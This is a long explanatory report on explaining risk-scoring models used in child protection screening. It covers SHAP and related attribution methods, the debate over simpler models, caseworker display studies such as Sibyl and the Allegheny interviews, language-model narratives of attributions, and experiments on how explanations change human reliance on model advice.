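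In log-odds, the order makes no difference if we treat the features as independent. Revealing the referrals replaces the average of 1 with the child's 5 and adds 0.30 × 4, whatever group *S* came before. Every bracket therefore equals +1.20, and since the weights add up to one, the formula reduces to the coefficient rule. Lundberg and Lee give this result for all linear models. They give the intercept as the starting point, but the contributions add up to the child's score only if they start from the average output. Starting from the intercept of −3.0, they would bring this child to −1.26 instead of −0.80.

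Lundberg and Lee's main argument for SHAP is that it alone among additive methods has three properties. The contributions and the baseline add up to the prediction. A missing input gets a contribution of zero. A feature's contribution doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature's effect grows or stays the same whatever the other inputs. This uniqueness holds only once someone has chosen a value function. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each value function yields its own set of Shapley values, and criticizes the most common choice.

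Exact values can also be slow to compute, because the number of groups doubles with every added feature. With 126 features there are about 10³⁸ groups. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) classes the general problem as NP-hard, meaning no known method stays fast as the number of features grows. SHAP software therefore samples groups or uses shortcuts for particular types of model. Exact values are quick to compute for a linear model.

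### When two features carry the same information

The value function has to fill in the features that aren't in *S*, and there are two common ways to do it. The interventional version draws their values at random from other children, while the conditional version draws only from children who resemble this one on the features in *S*.

Suppose the agency also stores a referral count from a state database. The model ignores this count, which always matches the agency's own. The interventional version gives the agency's count +1.20 and the state's count zero. The conditional version gives each +0.60, because learning either number reveals the other. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) confirms that only the interventional version guarantees zero for a feature that never changes the prediction. So the interventional version is better for a caseworker who wants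 to know whether the model used a particular record. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, but their approximation assumes that features are independent, which leads to the interventional version.

The interventional version has a weakness of its own, because it combines feature values that can't occur together. Allegheny County's 2019 model counted reports in the past 90 days and in the past 365. Random mixing produces hypothetical children with three reports in the past 90 days and none in the past 365. A linear model applies the same weights to these children as to any others. A more flexible model may produce almost any output for them, since its training data included no such children, and that output is still included in the average.

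In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues analyze an extreme case in which two features are always equal. For one class of models, they prove that changing the outputs only for impossible combinations, where the two features differ, can change the SHAP values without changing the predictions for real cases.

Linear models also have trouble with overlapping features, but the problem arises during training. When two features carry nearly the same information, LASSO can put all the weight on one and drop the other, and a small change in the data can reverse the choice. Retraining the model might therefore change the explanation for a family's score from reports in the past 90 days to reports in the past 365, even if the family's situation is the same.

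*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no method can avoid this problem, and a computer has checked the core proof. If two equally good models rank a pair of overlapping features in opposite orders, a ranking that is faithful to each model must change when the agency swaps one model for the other, so it isn't stable. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the pair unranked, which makes it incomplete.

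Leaving the two features unranked on a caseworker's screen seems acceptable. The agency could add their contributions and show the total on one line, labeled "recent reports". Hwang and colleagues do the same with race, adding up the contributions of its separate categories. The total should change less between versions of the model than either contribution does, but the agency has to decide which features to group.

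### Other ways to explain a prediction

Permutation importance is a global method. An analyst shuffles one feature's values among all the children in a test set and measures how much the model's accuracy drops. Overlap between features distorts this measure too. If two features carry the same information, shuffling either one may barely lower accuracy, so both can look unimportant.

Analysts also measure global importance by averaging the size of SHAP contributions across all cases. In the worked example, that average is 0.24 for public benefits, 0.19 for the missing birth date and 0.14 for infancy. Infancy has the lowest average because few children are infants, but its contribution to this child's score is much larger than the other two.

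LIME explains a single prediction by making many altered copies of the case, running the model on them, and fitting a simple linear model that gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's explanations have the same additive form as SHAP's, but its usual settings don't guarantee that the contributions add up to the prediction. With one particular weighting of the copies, LIME produces Shapley values. Anyone who runs LIME with its default settings is therefore choosing a weighting, often without noticing.

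A counterfactual explanation, which the CJEU suggested a court might accept, describes a change that would have led to a different result. Suppose the agency flags children with scores above 20 percent. This child would score just under 20 percent with three referrals instead of five, or if the child were not an infant. Finding the smallest change requires deciding whether two referrals are a bigger difference than a year or so of age, and the model provides no way to compare them.

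*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* starts instead from the facts that are enough to guarantee the result. In the example, five referrals and infancy are enough together, though neither is enough alone. Even if the family received no benefits, the prediction would be 21 percent, still above the line. A measure that counted only such facts would give no credit to public benefits or the missing birth date, although SHAP gives some to both.

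Günther and colleagues cite earlier studies in which different methods gave very different explanations of the same prediction. Some of that disagreement comes from settings and sampling, but the four-feature model shows that explanations can differ even when every calculation is exact. In that model, "the most important factor" could mean infancy, which has the largest coefficient; prior referrals, which make the largest contribution; or public benefits, which matter more than infancy across the whole population.

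### From log-odds to a score of 18

Caseworkers see a score from 1 to 20, while the contributions in a logistic model are usually in log-odds. Converting them to percentages makes them easier to read, but the size of the change then depends on the child's starting risk. Adding 0.60 to the log-odds raises this child's risk from 31 to 45 percent, but it would raise the risk of a child at 2 percent to just under 4.

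Converting a percentage to a score adds another complication, because the score is a rank that also depends on other children's predictions. The same positive contribution might raise one child's score by several points and another's by none, and it can't raise a score that is already 20. A display could accurately list what raised the prediction, but a statement that infancy "added three points" would be a guess unless the score were recalculated.

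Allegheny County's household rules can make feature contributions more confusing, because the contributions would have to be those of the highest-scoring child, who may not be the one the caller was worried about. Feature contributions also cannot explain the age limits behind the high-risk and low-risk labels, because the county applies those limits outside the model.

### What the sign of a contribution means

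A feature can make a positive contribution to a risk score even when increasing its value would lower the score, although it is natural to read the contribution as "more of this means more risk". Suppose a model predicts high risk for babies, with risk falling through early childhood and rising again in adolescence. A two-year-old's age may make a positive contribution because predicted risk at that age is above average, yet a slightly older child would get a lower prediction.

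*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. The theorem covers methods, including SHAP, that have two properties. The contributions must add up to the score's difference from the baseline, and when features don't interact, each feature's contribution must be the one it would get on its own. The theorem also requires a highly flexible model, such as a neural network.

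Under those conditions, for any contribution SHAP might report for a feature, there are two possible models that both produce it, one whose output rises with the feature near this case and one whose output falls. This is possible because a model's behavior far from the case can be changed until the contributions match. Someone who sees only the contribution can't distinguish the two models, and no rule for interpreting it can guarantee better results than guessing.

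A worst-case proof might matter little for models used in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether SHAP showed the direction in which a feature would move the prediction. It did little better than chance. On simple tabular data, LIME and plain gradients, which measure the model's slope at the case itself, could do better. The researchers recommend changing the feature, running the model again and looking at the result. A county could easily build this check into a screen.

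The theorem does not apply to linear models. In the worked example, dividing a feature's contribution by the difference between the child's value and the average gives the coefficient. The sign of the contribution alone can still be misleading. For example, a child with no prior referrals gets −0.30 for that feature, although more referrals would raise the prediction. A child whose parent's birth date is on file gets +0.12 because missing dates lower predictions.

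Günther and colleagues explain why SHAP can show how a linear model behaves on other cases. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some of the ways the model might behave on other cases, beyond those the prediction already ruled out. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative when the depth is limited. It is also uninformative for some models that add up a separate curve for each feature, even though it correctly reports how far each curve is from its average. If the curve for age can jump without limit, knowing its height at age two reveals nothing about its height at age three.

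A caseworker learns more from a contribution if she also knows what kind of model produced it. The statement "each extra referral always adds the same amount" may be as useful to her as the number beside it. One advantage of the counties' LASSO models is that their screens could include such a statement, but none does.

### Neither a cause nor a lever

Even a clear explanation of a model describes only how the model works. *Pitfalls to Avoid when Interpreting Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König et al., 2020) lists unjustified causal interpretation as a common error, as well as ignoring dependence between features and interpreting a model that predicts new cases badly.

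Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues demonstrate the error in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's own documentation. They simulated customers and programmed their behavior, so they knew the true causes. SHAP showed that customers who reported more software bugs were more likely to renew a subscription. In the simulation, reporting a bug had no effect and encountering one made renewal less likely, but heavy users encountered more bugs and also renewed more. Large discounts seemed to drive customers away because sales staff had offered them to people who were already likely to leave. The model also gave weight to advertising, which had no effect but overlapped with features that did.

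In child protection, parenting programs are a parallel to the discounts. Agencies offer them to families they are worried about, so taking part could raise a family's predicted risk even if the program helps. Using removal as the prediction target makes the problem worse, because a feature can predict removal by bringing a family to the agency's attention, even if it doesn't make the child any less safe.

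In the worked example, public benefits contribute +0.30, measured from the average of 0.4 rather than from zero. If the family gave up its benefits, the log-odds would therefore fall by the full coefficient of 0.50. The prediction would drop from 31 to 21 percent, but the infant would probably be worse off. Prior referrals make the largest contribution, but nobody can undo them. The list of contributions therefore gives a caseworker little to act on in helping the family, though it could prompt her to check whether the old referrals involve the adults now in the home.

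### The case for simpler models

Some researchers conclude that agencies should use simple models instead of trying to explain complex ones. The best-known argument for this is in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). Its central point is that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones.

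She also argues that simple methods are often about as accurate as complex ones when the data are structured and the features are meaningful. In her own work on electrical failures in New York City, the methods differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results let her team find faults in the data, and fixing those faults improved the predictions considerably more than changing the method did.

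Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. It takes more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, more than half of completed surveys will contain a mistake. She reports that a model with three if-then rules, using age, sex and prior offenses, predicts arrest equally well. She proposes that no one should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. Her weaker proposal would require developers to report how accurate an interpretable model would be.

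Lundberg and Lee accept part of this. They write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, but they consider complex models worth explaining because those models often achieve the highest accuracy on large datasets. The disagreement is therefore largely empirical, and the answer may differ from one agency to another. In *A Conceptual Framework for Using Machine Learning to Support Child Welfare Decisions*, Chor, Rodolfa and Ghani (2022) recommend that an agency test many kinds of model on data from after the training period, include a crude benchmark such as ranking children by one or two features, and let the people affected judge whether any gain in accuracy is worth the loss of interpretability.

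Douglas County chose LASSO over the somewhat more accurate XGBoost, which fits Rudin's view that choosing an interpretable model often sacrifices little accuracy. Her complaint about unfaithful explanations doesn't apply to the county's model, because its feature contributions can be exact. But the model wouldn't fully satisfy her, because it has 460 features, too many for a caseworker to keep in mind. She suggests that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two.

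Rudin's most relevant objection for child protection concerns information the model doesn't use. COMPAS omits the seriousness of the current crime, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. The two Colorado tools similarly omit the current allegation. A list of contributions would not reveal the gap because it covers only the model's inputs. A short scoring sheet would make the omission easier to spot, as would a sentence on the existing screen saying that the score doesn't take the caller's allegation into account. Adding that sentence would be much easier than replacing the model.

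### A readable sheet that measured the wrong things

Child protection agencies used readable scoring sheets long before they used machine learning, so their experience is a test of how much readability achieves. More than 30 states adopted the Washington Assessment of Risk Model (WARM), in which caseworkers rate a family on a list of risk factors during an investigation. Caseworkers can see every item and fill in the ratings themselves.

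*How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) compared WARM ratings with the written case notes for the same families. The data came from an earlier study of 2,000 Washington cases, in which researchers had converted the notes into numerical codes. Among cases where the notes described an unsafe home, 31.5 percent had a WARM rating of "no risk" for that item. The figure was 27 percent for economic hardship and 25 percent for medical evidence of sexual abuse. Conversely, where the notes indicated no risk from a child's inability to protect themselves, the WARM rating was moderate to high risk in 45 percent of cases.

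Saxena and colleagues stress that these figures don't measure WARM's accuracy, because the same caseworker usually produced both records and either could be incomplete. A caseworker might record sexual abuse as high risk on the sheet and then write in the other record that the mother had removed the abuser, so the child was no longer in danger. Both entries would be right, but the training data for a model built only on the sheet would not include what the mother did.

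The researchers then fitted a regression to see which items were associated with a high overall risk rating. "Cooperation with agency" had the largest positive coefficient, 0.42, so each step toward poorer cooperation multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.5. The caseworker scores this item by impression, and a parent may be uncooperative partly because the caseworker handled the first visit badly. The item was also strongly correlated with other subjective ratings, such as parenting skills and nurturance, so the regression can't cleanly separate their influences.

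Saxena and colleagues describe cooperation as a significant predictor of the risk of maltreatment, which goes further than their analysis allows. The outcome in their regression was the overall risk rating, not later harm to the child. The result shows that caseworkers who found parents uncooperative also tended to rate them as high-risk, but not whether those children were in more danger.

Some of the other coefficients are hard to believe. A higher rating for "deviant arousal" in the main caregiver went with lower overall risk, while the same rating in a second caregiver went with higher risk. Overlap among the items or a small number of such cases could have reversed the sign for the main caregiver, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the main caregiver's deviance protects the child. The published table doesn't include enough information to tell which explanation is right.

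Although WARM was readable, it still gave a questionable item a lot of weight. Its readability did help outsiders find the problem, because Saxena and colleagues could identify the item and who scored it, and question what it measured. A critic of a county's LASSO model could do the same using its coefficients and feature definitions. To learn whether cooperation predicts harm, however, a researcher would need to track what happened to the children.

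## Explanation displays designed and tested with caseworkers

The screens in Allegheny, Douglas and Larimer counties don't list the factors behind a risk score, so researchers had to build their own displays to study how caseworkers would use such a list. The most thorough attempt is Sibyl, a prototype that shows feature contributions beside the score. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a year of work with 19 social workers and supervisors who screen reports in a Colorado county. The county is apparently Larimer, since the paper thanks its staff. Rhema Vaithianathan, whose group built the county's model, is one of the paper's four authors. The project aimed to make that model easier to use and did not examine whether the county should use it.

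### Teams with a score and no explanation

In December 2019 the researchers spent two days watching the county's teams screen reports without the model. Teams spent five to ten minutes on each report, mostly going through the details, and then decided after only a minute or two of discussion. They spent much of the time sorting facts into what social workers call risk factors and protective factors. A very young child or an adult's criminal record was a risk factor, for example, while a mother's steps to keep an aggressive partner away from her children were a protective factor.

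Later, over video, the 19 screeners split into three teams, and each team decided seven to nine real past referrals, this time with the model's 1-to-20 score but no explanation of it. Four problems came up. Teams tended to ignore the score when it contradicted their own judgment, which the researchers classed as a lack of trust. They also had no settled way to handle a disagreement with the score. One team responded to a surprisingly high score by searching the family's history for what might have caused it. Another said it didn't know enough about what the score meant to use it accurately, and wished it knew "how we got to the score". The same team raised the ethical worry that people might look only at the number and stop thinking critically.

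The researchers started with a list of seven possible problems, drawn from 55 papers, and judged that three did not arise here. Screeners were already accountable for their decisions and already knew what an investigation could lead to. The researchers also ruled out the possibility that the model predicts the wrong thing for the decision, because its developers had intended it to provide relevant information. But workers in Allegheny County later told other researchers that removal within two years was not the risk they were trying to judge.

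### Five displays, four of them tested

The screeners were sure they wanted to know why the model gave a particular score, and they expected that seeing the importance of each factor would help. They also liked the idea of a display showing what could change to lower a child's risk. The model could not support such a display because it had learned correlations rather than causes.

Zytek and colleagues designed five displays and showed mock-ups to the screeners. They then tested four of the displays in a formal user study. After each case, participants marked which displays had helped.

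| Display | What it shows | Helpful to experts | Helpful to non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-specific details | How much each factor raised or lowered this child's score | 91.8% of analyses | 90.7% |
| Factor distributions | Factor values among past children with a given score, and how many of them left home | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Sandbox | How the score would change if some factors were different | 16.4% | 22.6% |
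| Global factor importance | Which factors matter most across all cases | 0% | 0% |
| Similar cases | Timelines of past cases with similar factor values | Not in the study | Not in the study |

The researchers expected the similar-cases display to build trust by showing how earlier cases turned out, but screeners told them that good practice discourages deciding a case by its resemblance to another, since this can lead to bias or self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, if the agency removed children from similar families in the past, those removals become a reason to remove children again. County officials thought reviewers might use the display after the fact to look into odd predictions, but the researchers left it out of the study.

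The study's participants were 13 of the county's screeners, who served as experts, and 12 data scientists and social scientists, who served as non-experts. The non-experts went first so that the researchers could fix obvious faults. Everyone watched a short video and then received seven cases, each with a score and the four displays. The written allegations came from real reports with the names changed, and a program called CTGAN generated factor values that resembled the county's records. The experts completed 73 case analyses and the non-experts 75.

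The preference for feature contributions is so large that it is probably real, but the figure needs careful reading. MIT News' *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* reports it as more than 90 percent of screeners, when it is a share of case analyses, and all 73 analyses came from the same 13 people. The case-specific page also opened by default for screeners, who are used to deciding quickly. Global importance scored zero, but the study measured only what helped during a case. Screeners had already said that this display would suit training better than live decisions, and that the sandbox would suit supervision.

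Participants also rated how much the score had affected each decision. Experts chose "a lot" or "a great deal" in 15.6 percent of cases and non-experts in 46.4 percent. One non-expert admitted having no idea what was going on in a case description and said they would "completely defer to the model". Another used the score to justify screening a report out without studying the factors. The gap is consistent with people relying more on a score when they know less about the field. It can't show whether the explanations changed how much participants relied on the score, because nobody in the study worked without explanations.

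The reasons people gave for trusting the score are less encouraging than the helpfulness figures. The most common, given in ten answers, was that the score matched the screener's own view. A caseworker who trusts a score mainly when it agrees with her will rarely learn anything from it. Eight answers mentioned the display of risk and protective factors, and eight more named particular factors. One hope for explanations is that caseworkers could spot and discount a misleading factor while still using the rest of the score. Zytek and colleagues saw no sign of screeners doing this. When screeners thought the model was wrong about a child, they tended to dismiss it altogether.

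The study did not measure whether anyone made better decisions. It could not have checked decisions against outcomes, because the cases were partly synthetic and included no real child's later history. Helpfulness, trust and reliance were self-reported. The synthetic data may have caused some of the distrust, since one participant complained of discrepancies between the referral and the information in the tool. According to MIT News, the researchers planned a quantitative study on real cases before preparing Sibyl for deployment.

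### Why a missing birth date looked protective

Much of the screeners' criticism was about how the display presented the model's factors. The original version listed all 400 or so, many with weights at or near zero, and one participant asked to see only the "material" ones. The revised version shows the ten largest contributions, with a button for the rest. Teams can read this page in the time they have, but many small contributions can add up, so the ten bars may not account for the whole score.

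The model stored a child's age both as a number and as a set of yes-or-no bands, such as under one or between one and three, and each had its own bar. An age band could therefore appear to matter a great deal while age in years did not. In the sandbox, a user could move a child into another band without changing the child's age. The researchers merged such factors into one line and added up their contributions.

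Yes-or-no factors needed rewording too. The original display put "true" or "false" beside each factor, so the entry for an only child read, in effect, "child has siblings: false". A screener had to work out what that meant before judging whether it mattered. The new version uses only true statements, such as "child does not have siblings".

The researchers also chose to label factors in Sibyl as "risk" or "protective" rather than "positive" or "negative", because a contribution that is positive in the statistical sense raises the risk score, which is bad news to a screener. Risk factors have red bars pointing right, and protective factors have blue bars pointing left. Screeners can put the two groups side by side, as they already do in discussion.

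These labels are familiar, but they can mislead. One screener noticed that two parents' missing birth dates had produced a large blue bar, and couldn't imagine that this was protective. The bar may well have described the model correctly. As in the earlier four-feature example, the agency probably found less history because it couldn't match the parents to other records. But "protective" wrongly implies that missing birth dates make a child safer. The label "lowers the score" would have been accurate.

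In one of Sibyl's examples, a child's two past referrals lower the risk score because the average referred child has more. A screener would see a history of suspected maltreatment listed as protective. Zytek told MIT News that a screener who saw three referrals lower a score might stop trusting the model even though it was working correctly. Showing the average beside the child's value could prevent some of this.

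All of these confusions arose with a LASSO model, a type that people often call inherently interpretable. Zytek and colleagues concluded that being able to interpret a model's factors may matter most to the people using it. They also warned, though they did not test this, that listing protective factors before risks might lead to different decisions than listing risks first, because people give too much weight to whatever is most recent or memorable.

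### What makes a feature interpretable

Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, tried to identify more precisely what had gone wrong, drawing on child welfare and four other fields, including heart surgery and cybersecurity. Of the 106 papers they reviewed that mention interpretable features, only 30 offered any definition, and only one had measured interpretability by testing users. Their taxonomy separates several properties that are usually grouped together as "interpretable", and four of them explain most of what happened with Sibyl.

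| Property | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | No unfamiliar codes | "Mother is missing date of birth" instead of "M_miss_DOB" |
| Human-worded | The phrasing users would naturally choose | "The child has no siblings" |
| Understandable | A real-world quantity that users can reason about | Age, but not the logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | Users have reason to believe it is related to the prediction target | Past referrals, but not a missing birth date |

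The missing birth date baffled the screener because, although readable and understandable, it isn't meaningful. Better wording can't fix this. The developers could explain why the factor lowers the score or leave it out of the model, though leaving it out might reduce accuracy. Zytek and colleagues point out that a feature can predict well without being meaningful, or seem meaningful and predict nothing. They suggest that models restricted to meaningful features may perform better on new cases.

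Agencies should be wary of keeping a puzzling feature in the model while hiding it from the display. Screeners in Colorado were puzzled that the model used features related to food aid, which seemed to them unrelated to removal. If such a feature raises scores because poorer families have more contact with public services, a caseworker or an auditor might want to object to it, but they can't if it is hidden from them.

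Other problems are easier to solve. Developers routinely change data into a form that suits the model, for example by splitting a category into yes-or-no columns or rescaling numbers. The taxonomy paper argues that they should change it back before showing it to anyone. Developers can also use age groups that follow child development, such as infant, toddler and teenager, which screeners often referred to. They can combine counts of physical, sexual and emotional abuse referrals into one total, which shortens the list, though a caseworker may well want to know if all the referrals were for sexual abuse.

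The taxonomy also includes trackability, which lets a user trace a feature back to the records behind it. The paper recommends trackability for surgeons, but its child welfare recommendations cover only meaning, understandability and wording. Workers in Allegheny County also wanted trackability.

### Ten ideas for the Allegheny hotline

In *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) presented ten ideas for new displays, seven of them with sketches, to 12 screeners and supervisors who used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool daily. The workers knew the tool only as a score and had no working version of the displays to try, so they had to imagine how they would use an explanation. Interviews took place during working hours and not everyone saw every idea, so the number of responses to each was small.

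Six of eight workers thought it would help to see the factors that had influenced a score alongside relevant factors the tool had not used. Six of seven at least somewhat favored a prompt about factors they might have missed, shown when they disagreed with the score. Screeners have already gathered the family's history by the time they run the tool, and one wanted the display to focus on anything unusual that had raised the score. That would also make caseworkers less likely to count the same reports twice. A supervisor thought the list of main factors would provide grounds for overriding the score if those factors had little relevance to the case.

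The screeners needed more than a bare list, however. When shown a sample line saying that this was a mother's fourth referral, one screener immediately asked what was in the report. The four referrals might concern the same incident or come from people reporting each other in retaliation, and the screener believed that enough referrals would produce a high score either way. Linking the line to the earlier reports would answer the screener's question, whereas stating its contribution to the score more precisely would not.

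The most popular idea would let workers remove factors or people from the calculation and see a new score. All eight workers who saw it expected it to be helpful. A supervisor described a father who went to jail ten years ago and is now "a productive citizen", but the tool still counts his jail record. Workers also complained that the rules made them include relatives who had died or had no part in the child's life. As safeguards, two screeners proposed showing the supervisor both scores, and a supervisor suggested requiring a written reason for each change.

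Letting workers remove factors from a score would be a good way to find out what is driving it, but an agency should hesitate before using the adjusted score to make decisions. The developers chose the weights and tested the model's accuracy with all the factors included, so nobody knows how accurate the score is after a worker removes one. A worker could also keep removing factors until the score matched her own view, and requiring a written reason would only partly prevent this.

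Six of nine participants thought a display of similar cases would be at least somewhat useful, two did not, and one was unsure. Some liked having past outcomes to back up a recommendation. The paper's title comes from a supervisor who objected to the principle, on the ground that a neighbor's case has no bearing on what is happening in your house. The objections were much the same as in Colorado, but more of the Allegheny workers saw a benefit, so the decision to drop this display from Sibyl may not reflect what caseworkers elsewhere would want.

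Workers also had mixed reactions to displays of uncertainty. When the researchers drew a probability curve over the score, some workers said they would ignore it and read off the peak. They responded better to a warning that a case was unusual, with the reasons. One screener remembered a child with serious behavioral health problems who had been treated in another county. The tool had no record of the treatment and gave a low score, but the hotline screened the child in anyway. A supervisor thought another sample warning, that the report named no perpetrator, was pointless because anyone reading the report would notice. The useful warnings seem to be about gaps in the data that caseworkers can't see for themselves.

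The researchers asked five workers whether the tool was predicting a different kind of risk from the one they were assessing, and all five agreed that it was. Two said they think about a child's safety over the coming days or months, whereas the tool predicts removal over two years. Even a clear display of feature contributions can't resolve this mismatch, because it would explain the tool's prediction of removal, not the risk the caseworker is assessing.

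### Practice instead of a display

Some of what a caseworker needs to know about a model is the same for every case, so she could learn it beforehand. Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI*, argue that designers should begin with what users need to be able to do, such as recognizing cases in which the model is less reliable, and then work out how to teach it. They sketched two exercises for hotline workers. In one, the worker decides past cases with the help of the score and gets immediate feedback. In the other, she guesses the score and sees how close she came. The choice of feedback matters because marking her decisions against the model's own prediction target will teach her to decide as the model would.

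In *Training Towards Critical Use*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) tested practice with a predictive model in a randomized online experiment on child maltreatment screening. The practice was meant to build "critical use", the ability to weigh a prediction against knowledge that the person has and the model lacks. This ability can be studied even though there is no agreed right answer for each case. After practicing, novices disagreed with the model in patterns similar to those of experienced workers. The novices' explanations showed that they had used the written case narratives, which the model could not read, to learn when to rely on it.

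This result is promising for places like Colorado, where the models omit the current allegation and caseworkers have to supply it themselves. However, the experiment compared participants with experienced workers, who may share blind spots, so a novice could come to resemble them without making better decisions. The experiment also tested practice with predictions, so we don't know whether feature contributions would have added anything.

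Practitioners elsewhere in social services also worry about inexperienced workers. In *Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025), a participatory design study, one participant spoke of "spoonfeeding" junior staff, and another doubted that juniors would notice when the AI's output was poor. An experienced worker knew which parenting workshops were available locally and could judge, as the AI could not, whether they would suit a client. Another participant noted that people would eventually be able to see what the tool had recommended and that the worker had done something else. That gives workers a reason to follow advice they think is wrong, and they would still have that reason if they understood the advice better.

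*Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026) sets considerably higher expectations for social workers who take jobs choosing or overseeing such systems. They should understand how developers train and evaluate a model, where it fails, and what they can and cannot conclude from an accuracy figure. The paper proposes teaching this through continuing education, which nearly every jurisdiction that licenses social workers requires for license renewal. Unlicensed hotline screeners would need to get this training from their employers.

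### Turning contributions into prose

Even ten well-labeled bars take some effort to read, and several research groups have tried having a language model describe them in a short paragraph. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023) did this with GPT-4. Usually, SHAP calculates the contributions and the language model only puts them into words, which gives it less opportunity to make things up than if it were asked to explain the prediction directly. The experiments below used house prices, exam results, mushrooms and computer files, and none involved caseworkers or child welfare records.

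In *LLMs for XAI*, Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write 90 narratives explaining predictions of house prices and student performance. Each narrative covered the three largest contributions to the prediction. The researchers rated the narratives themselves, on a scale where 2 means no errors and 0 means at least one objective error. GPT-3.5 averaged 1.21 and GPT-4 averaged 1.79. The researchers thought high-stakes decisions would need a consistent 2.

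They also showed 20 people, recruited online, the best-rated narratives alongside bar charts of the same contributions. Twelve preferred the prose and four the charts. On a five-point scale, participants rated the prose 3.86 and the charts 3.09 for helping them know when to trust the algorithm. But the study didn't test whether they could tell when to trust it, and fluent prose could easily make people more confident without making them better at spotting a bad prediction.

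*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) added an automatic check. One copy of GPT-4o wrote the narratives and another graded them for accuracy, completeness and style, while a formula based on word count graded their length. With a plain instruction and no examples, the narratives received full marks for accuracy but were long and stiff. A single hand-written example made them much shorter and more natural, but the accuracy grade fell to 82 percent of the maximum, and to 78 percent with five examples. The best overall combination, one hand-written example and three machine-written ones that had already passed the grader, brought the accuracy grade back up to 95 percent.

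Some of these apparent errors were the grader's mistakes. For one set of computer files, the hand-written examples used comparisons such as "larger", but the grader had no information about typical file sizes. In the two best-performing setups, every narrative about those files got zero for accuracy. The grader also marked a correct statement about a mushroom as inaccurate. It had agreed with human judgments on 96 percent of 50 test items, but the researchers had used those same items to adjust its instructions, so the figure is probably too high. A caseworker needs comparisons to understand why two past referrals lowered a score, so an agency would have to give the averages to both the writer and the grader.

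Zytek and colleagues suggest falling back on the ordinary chart whenever a narrative gets a low grade. That could catch a wrong number or a reversed direction, and newer language models probably make fewer of those mistakes than GPT-4o did. A made-up reason is harder to catch. *How good is my story?* (2024) notes that language models put assumptions into their narratives that nobody can check against the SHAP values. It suggests using perplexity instead, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. But a false explanation can also be predictable. If the parents' birth dates are missing, for example, a language model might write that the parents are probably not involved in the child's life. A screener who had rightly been suspicious of the blue bar would then have a reason to accept it.

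An agency with a linear model could produce readable explanations without a language model. Someone who knows both the records and the work could write two sentences for each feature, one for when it raises the score and one for when it lowers it, and the software could fill in the child's value and the average. The 2019 Allegheny model, with 126 features, would need about 250 sentences, and a caseworker could check all of them before anyone used one on a real case.

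## Controlled experiments on explanations and decision quality

In the Sibyl study, screeners marked feature contributions as helpful in about nine out of ten case analyses, but nobody tested whether their decisions improved. A controlled experiment can test this by using cases with known right answers and giving some people a model's advice alone and others the same advice with an explanation. Most of these experiments use paid online participants, and very few use social workers. Explanations often make people follow the advice more, including when it is wrong.

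### How to count good and bad reliance

Suppose a person judges 100 cases, sees a model's advice on each one, and then makes a final decision. The person's first judgment and the model's advice are both right in 60 cases and both wrong in 10. Only the advice is right in 20, and only the first judgment is right in 10.

| Who was right at first | Cases | Right final decisions, advice alone | Right final decisions, with explanations |
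|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the model | 20 | 12 | 16 |
| Only the person | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 79 | 80 |

With explanations, over-reliance has doubled, as people now abandon a correct judgment in six of the ten cases where only they were right, instead of three. Under-reliance has halved, from eight of 20 cases to four. A study that measured only accuracy would miss both changes and report that explanations made almost no difference. People with explanations get 80 cases right, the same number as the model alone, so the person still doesn't improve on the model's accuracy.

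If *a* is the share of good advice people accept and *r* the share of bad advice they resist, the number of right decisions here is 60 + 20*a* + 10*r*. Explanations add four right decisions by raising *a* and remove three by lowering *r*. If the person were the better judge, with 20 cases where only the person was right and 10 where only the model was, the same change in behavior would reduce right decisions from 80 to 76. An explanation that only makes people more likely to accept advice, good or bad, will therefore look useful in an experiment where the model is a much better judge than the participants.

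Researchers call *a* "relative AI reliance" and *r* "relative self-reliance". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which ten used these measures, introduced in 2023. Another ten used an older count that ignores what the person thought before seeing the advice. On that count, over-reliance in the example rises from 65 to 80 percent instead of from 30 to 60, because it includes the ten cases where the model and the person's initial answer were both wrong. This difference alone makes results from different studies hard to compare.

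Neither count distinguishes wrongly following a high risk score from wrongly following a low one. The first error sends an investigator to a family that didn't need one, while the second may leave a child in danger. An agency would want separate figures for each.

### Results up to 2024

*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see how a model reached its prediction were sometimes less likely to notice large errors. According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), these participants had concentrated on the model's reasoning instead of the case.

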